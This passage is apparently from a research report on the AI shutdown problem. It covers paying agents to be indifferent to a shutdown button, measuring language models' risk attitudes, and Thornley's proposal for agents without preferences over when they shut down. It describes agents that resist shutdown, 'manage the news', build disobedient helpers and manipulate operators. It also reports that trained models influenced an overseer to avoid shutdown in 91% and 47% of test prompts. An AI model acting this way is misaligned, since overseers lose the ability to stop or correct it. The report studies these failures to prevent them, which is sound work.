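If designers don't want to assume that their model maximizes expected utility, they have to measure how it values risk and calculate the payment from that. If the model folds back, they only need its certainty equivalent for continuing, which for agent B is 25. If it reduces the press and the task to one lottery, they also need its weighting function. In both cases the measurements are useful only if they stay the same when somebody rewords the question or raises the stakes. (All figures for the button and for agents A and B are again original to this report.)

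### Utility, weights and measurement error

Suppose an agent has linear utility and a weighting function w. In the running example, the payment that keeps its value constant at every press probability q is

c = 100 · [w(0.5) − w((1 − q)/2)] / [w((1 + q)/2) − w((1 − q)/2)]

For agent B this gives 50 − 25q, as before. When q is small, the three weights are nearly equal, so a small error in one of them changes the payment a lot. At q = 0.01 the right payment for agent B is 49.75. If the designers measured its certainty equivalent for the coin toss as 25.1 instead of 25, and got the other two weights right, they would calculate a payment of 59.75. They would do better to fit a smooth curve to many measurements. For any smooth w that is rising at one half, the payment approaches 50 as q approaches 0.

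The designers can't work out the weights from single-prize gambles alone, because agents A and B value all of them alike. In 1996, Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published a method that avoids this problem by keeping the probabilities fixed and varying the payoffs. The designers ask what x would make an even chance of x or 0 as good as an even chance of 100 or 10. Then they replace the 100 with that x and ask again. Agent B answers 130 and then 160, while agent A answers about 173 and then 266. The weights are the same in every gamble, so they cancel, and the step from 100 to the first answer adds as much utility as the step from the first answer to the second. Agent B's steps are both 30, so its utility is linear. Agent A's steps grow from 73 to 93, so its utility is concave. Once the designers know the utility function, they can work out the weights from certainty equivalents.

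### Portfolio choices as a random utility model

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models, seven with public weights and five proprietary ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They asked each model to choose between two annual financial portfolios and answer with a single letter. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%.

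A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and draws a token with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is a setting called temperature. Buchanan and Foster show that this is the same formula that the economist Daniel McFadden used in the early 1970s for people whose choices vary. In his random utility model, a chooser adds random noise to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. The difference between the logits for "A" and "B" then measures how much better the language model finds A. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the open models directly. They asked the proprietary models each question repeatedly and estimated the differences from how often each letter came up.

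They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a positive β means risk aversion. Every model had a positive β, and the estimates ran from about 0.003 to 0.011. Take a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. With the lowest estimate, for Qwen3 8B, it is as good as a sure return of 7.1%. With the highest, for Ministral 3 8B, it is as good as a sure loss of 1.3%. (These conversions are original to this report.)

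Rewording the question could make just as large a difference. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the sentences with a compact list, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.009 to almost zero, which means the same portfolio is worth a sure 9.9% to it instead of a sure 0.9%. Gemma 4 31B's β varied much less, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050 for all three wordings.

Even a stable β wouldn't show whether a model resembles agent A or agent B. The formula is a form of expected utility, and the prompts give no probabilities to weight. If each portfolio were an even chance of μ + σ or μ − σ, agent B would value it at μ − 0.5σ. Agent B's penalty for risk would then grow with σ, while the formula's grows with σ². Buchanan and Foster report estimates only for the squared form, so one of their risk-averse models could have a weighting function.

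### Six tests of consistency

Before estimating β, Buchanan and Foster tested whether each model's choices were consistent enough to describe with a utility function.

| Test | What the model should do | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the listed letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favor a higher return with lower risk | 1.000 |
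| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did well when one portfolio was plainly better but badly when the difference should not have mattered. On a single comparison, a score of 0.122 on the last test would mean that the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 that it changed them by about 17%.

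Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns which options are on the menu, whereas the independence axiom concerns mixing lotteries with a third lottery. Agent B violates the axiom but would pass a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the value it gives a lottery doesn't depend on what else is available. Conversely, an agent could satisfy the axiom within each menu but fail the test, if it maximized expected utility with a different utility function whenever there were three options. The low scores on this test therefore don't show that language models violate the independence axiom. The test is closer to Thornley's condition that preferences should not depend on the option set, although it measures odds and his condition concerns the order of preference.

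### Choices near indifference

Buchanan and Foster showed the open models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs when the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42% when the fitted utilities of the two portfolios were equal. (The main text says the bias is harmless because it appears only when the portfolios are identical, but these figures, from the appendix, contradict that.)

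Asking a model to explain its reasoning first did not help. In the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, position originally had about the same effect as 1 to 4.5 percentage points of extra return. With reasoning, the effect was between 1.9 and 14.4 points, and in Qwen3 8B it switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. (The conversion into returns is original to this report.)

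Compensation also creates a tie between raising the press probability, lowering it and leaving it alone, so a model might choose whichever option its instructions list first. Adding a fourth, useless action might change the relative odds of it choosing each of the other three.

A model that samples its answers can't meet the definition of behavioral indifference exactly. In a random utility model, a tie between two options means that the model chooses each half the time, so it would press its own button half the time if pressing required no sacrifice and its only alternative was to do nothing. It would also sometimes accept a slightly worse option and get nothing in return. Under Buchanan and Foster's estimates, Gemma 4 31B would choose a portfolio that was worse by one percentage point of return nearly one time in five, and Llama 3.1 8B would do so 49% of the time. Designers can still check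 whether a model makes a sacrifice to change the press probability more often than it makes the same sacrifice for an action that has no effect.

### Asking the model for a price

Economists often measure certainty equivalents with a method that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. The owner of a lottery names the lowest price at which they would sell it, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the named price, the owner sells at the drawn price. Otherwise the owner keeps the lottery. An expected-utility maximizer does best by naming its true certainty equivalent, because naming a higher price might make it miss a good offer and naming a lower one might make it sell for too little.

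In 1987 Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed that this reasoning can fail for someone who violates independence. The random draw combines the possible sale and the lottery into one larger gamble, and an owner who reduces that gamble may prefer to name a different price. Suppose the drawn price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Agent B values the coin toss at 25, but it does best by naming about 38.2. If prices only go up to 50, it names 50 and never sells. Agent A names 25 in both cases. Designers who took agent B's first answer at face value would set a payment 13.2 too high for making the branches equal. (If agent B folded back, it would also name 25.)

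Paying for one choice selected at random from a long list has a similar defect, because the random selection turns all the choices into one gamble. It is safer to offer a single choice between the coin toss and a sure amount, with nothing else at stake, and to vary the sure amount between sessions. This is expensive with people, since each person can answer only one question. A language model can answer thousands, each in a fresh session with no memory of the others, which is how Buchanan and Foster ran their queries. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted when they presented eleven choices together instead of separately. Combining the choices into one gamble could have caused the shift, but so could the layout.

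A model that thinks about its copies might not treat choices as separate even if each is presented in a fresh session. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* that an agent that treats its choice as evidence about what its copies will choose may drift toward risk neutrality over many independent gambles. Its answers could then depend on how many copies it thinks are facing the same question.

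### Training a model to have a known attitude

Designers could instead train a model to have a risk attitude they choose. Buchanan and Foster tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, training it until the difference between its logits for "A" and "B" matched the one implied by a target β. They set targets of 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and 0.0045. On portfolios the model had not seen, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but based on their standard errors, both targets fall outside, although the errors are small, at about 13% and 1%.

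The training nearly removed the position bias between identical portfolios, raising the score for reflexivity from 0.836 to about 0.99. The score on irrelevant alternatives rose slightly for the near-neutral target but fell from 0.920 to 0.800 for the more cautious one. When Buchanan and Foster strengthened the near-neutral model's preferences by quadrupling the target differences between logits, its score on irrelevant alternatives fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

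All of these tests used portfolios like those in the training data. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether an attitude learned from small gambles would hold at enormous stakes. They were interested in Forethought's proposal to pay risk-averse AIs to cooperate, so they targeted the exponential utility function with α = 0.01. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it a choice between a safe option called "Cooperate" and riskier options with far larger prizes, at stakes spanning 98 orders of magnitude.

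| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | 70% |
| Fine-tuning that includes exactly tied options | 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adding a pattern to the model's activations | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta. According to an earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, the risk attitude partly carried over to GPU-hours, lives saved and money for a user.

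Training on such small prizes had an effect even at these stakes, which is impressive, but about 30% of choices were still wrong with the best methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet a reliable failsafe, and compensation would require more precision than a failsafe. An agent with α = 0.01 values an even chance of an astronomical prize or nothing at about $69, while a risk-neutral agent values it at half the prize. If a model sometimes behaves like one and sometimes like the other, no single payment makes it indifferent.

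Dhoot and colleagues trained four newer models on a description of a risk-averse character instead of on example gambles. They put the description in the prompt of a copy of each model and trained the model to answer as that copy would. They then tested risk aversion in new formats, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely" or by requiring the model to act through a software tool. On four of these tests, the best versions of two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained by Zhang and colleagues' methods. With two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

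The most important test for the button used gambles near the point where an agent with α = 0.01 would be indifferent. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on all of them. If designers assumed it had learned α = 0.01 and set the payment to match, it would prefer that somebody press the button. The training also made all four models favor immediate rewards more, so the right payment might depend on when the model would receive it.

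Even a designer who knows a model's risk attitude exactly may need more than the original formula. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training one model that takes a target level of risk as an input, so users can adjust its caution without retraining it. The paper also discusses earlier work that trained models on the conditional value at risk of their reward. A model that applied this measure to shutdown could have the same problem with equal branches as agent B. Designers who can choose a model's attitude have a good reason to choose one that satisfies independence.

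### Choices that models have to carry out

Most of these measurements come from hypothetical questions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that what people say they prefer often differs from what they do, and that researchers have found the same in language models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to do the one they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. This suggests that the consistency Mazeika and colleagues found in hypothetical choices also appears when models must act on their choices. But several models had large position biases, which the researchers had to remove statistically.

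*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. The researchers estimated seven models' utilities for outcomes such as saving the lives of people from particular countries, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the more valued outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

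The models could have done better work, since telling them directly to make an effort improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations. Promising to fund something harmful made their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman also describe an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did their tasks.

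Compensation has to work as an incentive, so these results are a reason for caution. A designer might find the payment that a model says is as good as continuing, and the model might then ignore it when it could disable the button. The results don't establish this, because giving something up to change the probability of a press is a choice between actions, which is more like choosing a task than writing a better essay. A model that ignores payments may also have no stake in shutdown, in which case it needs no compensation.

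### A direct test of the button

Designers could avoid relying on a theory of choice by testing whether a model gives up points to change the probability that the shutdown button is pressed. If the session continued, the model would work on a task that earns 100 points or nothing with equal chance. If it were shut down, the session would end and the model would receive a fixed number of points. The experimenters would first have to show that whatever the points buy affects the model's actions.

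To make the branches equal, the experimenters would first offer the model a choice between certain shutdown and certain continuation in fresh sessions. They would vary the compensation and the order of the options, and find the compensation at which the model chose each option equally often. This amount would include any value the model places on shutdown itself, which a test with only money or tokens would not measure.

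The experimenters would then tell the model that a random device will press the button with probability q, and offer to change q for a fee. A random device is better than a human operator because the model can't replace the stated probability with its own guess about what the operator will do. They would repeat this for values of q from 0 to 1. As a control, they would charge the same fee for an action that has no effect, such as renaming the button. The table shows the most that three agents would pay for a change of ten percentage points. A negative figure means the agent would have to receive that amount to accept the change. All three agents use reduction, and the optimistic agent has the weighting function √p.

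| Change in press probability | Agent A | Agent B | Optimistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0 | 0 | 2.25 | −1.38 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 | −1.75 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.68 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 0 | −1.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 | 2.25 | −4.76 |

Near the middle, small changes are worth so little that random variation in the answers would hide them. The experimenters would do better to offer to settle the button completely, for which agent B would pay up to 6.25 when q is 0.5. If agent B samples its answers and each point of value shifts the log odds of its choice by 0.1, then about 58% of the time it would pay a fee of 3 to settle the button, and about 43% of the time it would pay the same fee for the useless action. The experimenters would need around 160 trials of each to detect the difference reliably.

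A model that paid equally often for both might be maximizing expected utility, but it might also be folding back or satisfying only betweenness. To test whether its indifference was more general, the experimenters could add an even chance that the task succeeds before the button matters. An agent with weighted utility or disappointment aversion that reduces compound lotteries would then start paying to change q. The experimenters could also add a progress report, after which an agent B that folds back would need a different payment.

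Wang, Lobanova and colleagues describe a 2025 game by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck that is close to the necessary environment. In the game, a model tries to earn points but incurs a penalty, such as shutdown, if it earns the maximum. To adapt the game, an experimenter could make the shutdown happen with probability q, attach compensation to it and let the model spend points on changing q. A model that is indifferent at the game's stakes might not stay indifferent when much more depends on the button, so the experimenters would have to repeat the test with the largest stakes they could safely offer.

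## Copying the whole distribution of outcomes into the shutdown branch

Most of the payments considered so far are sure amounts, so a press replaces a gamble with a certainty. Agent B cares how likely that replacement is, even when it finds the gamble and the certainty equally good. The designers could remove the difference by paying with the same gamble. In the running example, they would toss a coin after a press and pay 100 or nothing. (This rule and all figures for the button are original to this report.)

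### The same lottery at every press probability

Let F be the distribution of outcomes that the agent expects if nobody presses the button. If a press leads to the same distribution, the agent's whole situation has the distribution

qF + (1 − q)F = F

In the example, the chance of getting 100 is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 at every q. An agent that reduces the two stages to one lottery, and cares only about the distribution of outcomes, therefore values its situation the same at every q. An agent that folds back replaces each branch with the certainty equivalent of F, so it faces the same sure amount whether or not anybody presses the button. It is therefore also indifferent to q.

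Neither argument uses independence or betweenness, and the designers don't need to know the agent's weighting function. Whatever q is, agents A and B value their situation at 25 and the optimistic agent values it at 70.7. If the agent has to give something up to change q, it gets the same lottery with every outcome lowered, which any agent that prefers more to less will refuse.

Copying the distribution also solves several problems that caused the sure payments to fail. Agent A's wealth no longer matters, because the two branches stay identical however rich it is. With an even chance of early success, the agent gets 100 with probability 0.75 whether a press is certain or impossible, so agents with weighted utility or disappointment aversion no longer prefer one to the other. If agent B can override a press at a cost of 1 and q is 0.5, a plan to accept shutdown is worth 25 and a plan to override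 is worth about 24.4. Naive, sophisticated and resolute versions of agent B all accept.

With the progress report described earlier, an agent B that folds back values continuing at 18.75 but values an immediate coin toss after a press at 25, so the copy would have to include the report as well as the outcomes. Since an agent that has shut down can't read a report, a sure payment of 18.75 may be simpler.

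### Knowledge of the agent and knowledge of the task

The table compares this rule with three earlier ones, including the payment that follows the press probability.

| Payment after a press | Running example | What the designers must know | Agents it makes indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 50 with linear utility | The utility the agent expects from continuing | Expected-utility maximizers |
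| Certainty equivalent | 25 for agents A and B | The sure amount the agent values as much as continuing | Expected-utility maximizers, maxmin agents and agents that fold back; agents that satisfy betweenness, if nothing else can happen |
| Payment that follows q | 50 − 25q for agent B | The agent's utility function, weighting function and estimate of q | The rank-dependent agent it was calculated for, if that agent reduces |
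| Copy of the distribution | 100 or 0 with equal chance | The distribution the agent expects from continuing | Agents that care only about the distribution of outcomes |

To copy the distribution, the designers need to know less about the agent's attitude to risk but more about its prospects. They also need to know how the agent itself sees those prospects, even if it is wrong. Armstrong argues that with indifference methods in general, designers should calculate with the agent's model of the world when it differs from the true one. Suppose that agent B thinks its chance of success is 0.6 and the designers copy a chance of 0.5. The agent then values continuing at 36 and a press at 25, so it would give up as much as 11 to avoid a press that was otherwise certain.

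If the agent has done many similar tasks, the designers could avoid estimating the distribution by giving the agent, on shutdown, one of its past results drawn at random. This works only if the agent expects its next result to resemble the earlier ones, and it doesn't help with a task that nobody has tried before.

### Where the copy fails

A maxmin agent that thinks its chance of success lies between 0.3 and 0.7 has no single expected distribution for the designers to copy. If a press instead pays 100 on the toss of a fair coin, the agent values a press at 50 and continuing at 30. If the payment depends on another event whose probability is unknown, the agent may be able to hedge, as it did when a press paid 100 exactly if the task would have failed.

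The designers could instead give the agent whatever it would have received for the task, which is 100 if it would have succeeded and nothing otherwise. The agent then gets 100 in exactly the same circumstances whether or not the operators press the button, so q doesn't matter under any prior it considers. But somebody has to find out how the task would have turned out. Another system might be able to do this by finishing the task, though not if the operators pressed the button because the task was dangerous.

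Copying the distribution works for an agent that follows prospect theory with a fixed reference point, because its valuation depends only on the distribution of outcomes. This holds even if the agent greatly overweights a small chance of a press. Copying also works in Kőszegi and Rabin's model. The agent expects the same coin toss however likely a press is, so announcing a shutdown doesn't change its reference point, and it values the toss at 18.75 in both branches.

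Copying the distribution fails to make the agent indifferent if pressing the button changes the agent's reference point. Suppose the agent measures outcomes from 50 while it is working and from 0 after a press, with linear value and a loss weight of 2.25. It values the coin toss at −31.25 if it continues and at 50 if the button is pressed. It would therefore prefer that the button be pressed, although the two lotteries are identical.

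An agent may also care about shutdown itself. If it would give up 10 to avoid being switched off, pressing the shutdown button in effect gives it 90 or −10 instead of 100 or 0, so the designers have to add 10 to both outcomes. They can't do this if no fixed amount would make up for being shut down, as with an agent that insists on finishing a building itself.

The agent might also be able to improve the distribution that the designers copy. Suppose it builds a device that presses the button whenever the agent's task is about to fail. The unpressed branch then always yields 100, so the copy in the pressed branch does too, and agent B's value rises from 25 to 100. Compensation equal to expected utility has the same defect. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, follows Soares et al. in calling this "managing the news". If compensation instead equals what the task would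 have yielded, the agent gains nothing from the device.

### Planning as if nobody will press the button

Even when compensation works, the agent's value depends only on what it expects if nobody presses the button. It therefore tries to make the unpressed branch as good as possible and ignores how its actions affect the pressed branch. Carey and Everitt describe such an agent as effectively assuming that no shutdown instruction can come. In the running example, it would spend 10 on equipment that returned 11 only if nobody pressed the button, even if the probability of a press were 0.99.

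An indifferent agent would also accept terrible bets on the button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes an agent that wants paperclips and can place a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. The agent takes the bet however likely a press is, because it is compensated for the loss. Copying the whole distribution doesn't help, because the copy includes the extra paperclip and the designers still have to make up for the million destroyed.

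Armstrong illustrates this with an agent whose losses don't count if a coin lands heads. The agent will bet any amount on tails, at any odds, as if it thought heads were impossible. If a reliable witness is about to announce the result, the agent will act as if the witness will probably say tails. A compensated agent would similarly fail to prepare for an operator's announcement that a press is coming.

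More dangerously, the agent may build helpers that don't obey the button. If a disobedient helper takes slightly fewer resources to build, the agent loses nothing by building it, because the helper's disobedience matters only after the button is pressed. The agent may then shut itself down while its helper carries on. Carey and Everitt's proof that utility indifference leads to obedience rules out this problem by assuming that the agent can still shut everything down, whatever it did earlier.

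They describe a repair called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent maximizes

E[R_N | do(no press)] + E[R_S | do(press)]

where R_N is its reward for the task, R_S penalizes any failure to shut down, and "do" means that somebody sets the button from outside. Both cases count, so the agent has a reason to keep its helpers obedient. The actual press probability doesn't appear. That would remain true if the designers replaced each expectation with agent B's valuation, so this method doesn't depend on expected utility to make the agent indifferent to q.

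Neither kind of indifference prevents a system from manipulating its operator when doing so increases its reward for other reasons. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an operator wants the system shut down half the time but, if the system has manipulated them, might not ask for this. Manipulation also increases the system's reward. A system with either kind of indifference manipulates the operator and then obeys, which gives the operator an expected utility of −1/4, compared with 0 for shutdown.

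### The war between Northland and Southland

*An Impossibility Proof* argues that bad bets are hard to avoid under any method. The proof concerns an agent that should pursue some goal while remaining indifferent to an event, such as a press. It has two conditions:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
- Weak indifference: if one action has higher expected utility when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, even if the two actions make the event more or less likely.

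In the story behind the proof, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should profit from betting on the war without caring who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He is also a pacifist who will probably persuade the king he visits to surrender, which leaves that country with a 10% chance of winning.

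| Courier goes to | Bet on | If Northland wins | If Southland wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, the sane pure bets condition requires the agent to prefer betting on Southland to betting on Northland. Sending him to Southland with the same bet pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer that. Once he is going to Southland, the agent must prefer to bet on Northland, and then to send him to Northland with that bet. This is the option it started with, so its preferences are circular.

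The conditions mention expected utility, but the steps depend on it to different degrees. If the amounts in the table are certain once the war is over, the weak indifference steps require only that the agent prefers more to less. The steps about pure bets depend on the agent's attitude to risk. Agent B still prefers the bet that averages 0.8, which it values at 0.71, to the one that averages 0.1, which it values at 0.01. An agent that judges each action by its worst outcome prefers the second bet, because its worst outcome is 0 and the first bet's is −0.1. This agent satisfies weak indifference without having cyclic preferences.

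One can rebuild the proof without expected utility so that it applies to agent B and most other agents. In this version, which is also original to this report, every bet offers a chance at the same prize. A bet on the country the courier visits has a 100% chance of winning the prize if that country wins the war and a 10% chance if it loses. A bet against that country has a 90% chance if the country loses and a 0% chance if it wins. The overall chances are then 19% for the first bet and 81% for the second, and every step of the circle replaces a lower chance of the prize with a higher one. Any agent that always prefers a higher chance of a prize, in each case and overall, therefore prefers to take every step.

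Weak indifference can also be derived from a more natural condition, that the agent should be indifferent between two actions with the same expected utility in each case. This derivation needs something like independence, because it assumes that improving each branch improves the whole. For agent B under reduction, replacing the coin toss after a press with a sure 26 improves that branch by 1 but, at q = 0.5, lowers the value of the whole situation from 25 to 19.25.

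A reader of the proof questioned whether designers should want sane pure bets. Suppose an AI can raise human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. Almost nobody would press the shutdown button in either case, so an agent that meets the condition would choose whichever method raises intelligence faster, which is the virus. The objection seems right. The proof's author advises looking for agents that violate one of the two conditions in limited and predictable ways.

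### Agents without preferences over when they shut down

Thornley proposes training agents that lack preferences about how long they run. He calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and measures its length by when the agent is shut down. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Here, an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Thornley intends this lack of preference to remain however much either option improves, unlike a tie created by compensation, which breaks if either side improves slightly.

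In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of staying on to make two more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of making the two later ones. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average, compared with 1.2 for allowing shutdown. But Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because doing so yields more paperclips whether shutdown comes early (1 instead of 0) or late (3 instead of 2).

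His proof assumes that an agent that lacks a preference between several prospects won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. He says that someone who likes every flavor on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. But if Agent B faced an even chance of a sure 25 or the coin toss, it would give up about 6 to lower the chance of the sure 25 to 1%.

This doesn't rule out using the method with agents like B, because the proof applies the assumption only to prospects of different lengths. An agent could weight probabilities as B does within each length, then add up the values for the different lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. In the running example, this agent would refuse to pay 1 to make a press less likely, because paying would leave it worse off by 1 whether shutdown came early or late. The designers wouldn't have to measure its certainty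 equivalent or pay it anything.

The designers may still need to know the agent's attitude to risk to make it useful. Many choices, such as an investment that pays off later, are worse if the agent is shut down early and better if it is shut down late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utilities for the different lengths of time before shutdown and ignores the probabilities of those lengths. The derivation assumes that the agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms within each length. The designers can choose how much each length counts by training the agent to be indifferent between particular even-odds lotteries. If they misjudge its attitude to risk, the agent may invest badly, but it would still have no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown.

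Such an agent would also make mistakes about bets, but usually milder ones. If the war's two outcomes were two lengths that had equal weight, the agent would take a bet averaging 0.1 instead of one averaging 0.8. But it would refuse to risk a million paperclips to gain one, unless early shutdown had almost no weight.

Thornley concedes other defects. An agent that wants money for its user would steal $2 instead of earning $1, even if the theft made early shutdown almost certain and probably cost the user a later $100. He answers that the operators can then shut the agent down and retrain it. The agent may also manage the news, or happen to build a factory on top of the button. He is less worried about successors, because copies of the agent would share its lack of preference, and training a different kind of agent would be difficult and easy to notice. This is less reassuring if the agent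 can hire or download other systems.

### Training results

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to choose at random between lengths. Their agents collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button delays shutdown. Each agent faces the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier attempts. On attempt i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

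where λ is a constant below 1, a is the number of earlier attempts on which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available and m is the most it could collect at that length. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always chooses the same one earns only about 62% of the basic reward by its tenth attempt. It does best by varying the length at random and collecting as much as it can at each.

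On new grids, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for how randomly they chose between lengths, where 1 is an even split between two lengths. Conventionally trained agents scored 0. The new agents also collected more of the coins available at their chosen length, about 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the conventionally trained agents. In a written version of the task, Cullen and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3.2 3B, which chose the best long option 436 times out of 1,000 and the best short option the other 564 times.

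They then gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown. Influencing the overseer had a higher expected reward, but leaving the overseer alone was better at each length. The conventionally trained model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the new one 47% of the time. This is an improvement, but an agent that satisfied Thornley's conditions would never have influenced the overseer. A rate close to one half suggests that the model may have learned to choose at random whenever one option delays shutdown.

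Thornley anticipated this problem. He argues that a competent agent will regard resisting and allowing shutdown as two lotteries over the same possible lengths, so it will compare them length by length. The grids contain no chance events, so they don't test whether trained agents do this, or whether their attitude to risk affects the result. Cullen and colleagues plan to test Neutrality+ in environments with chance.
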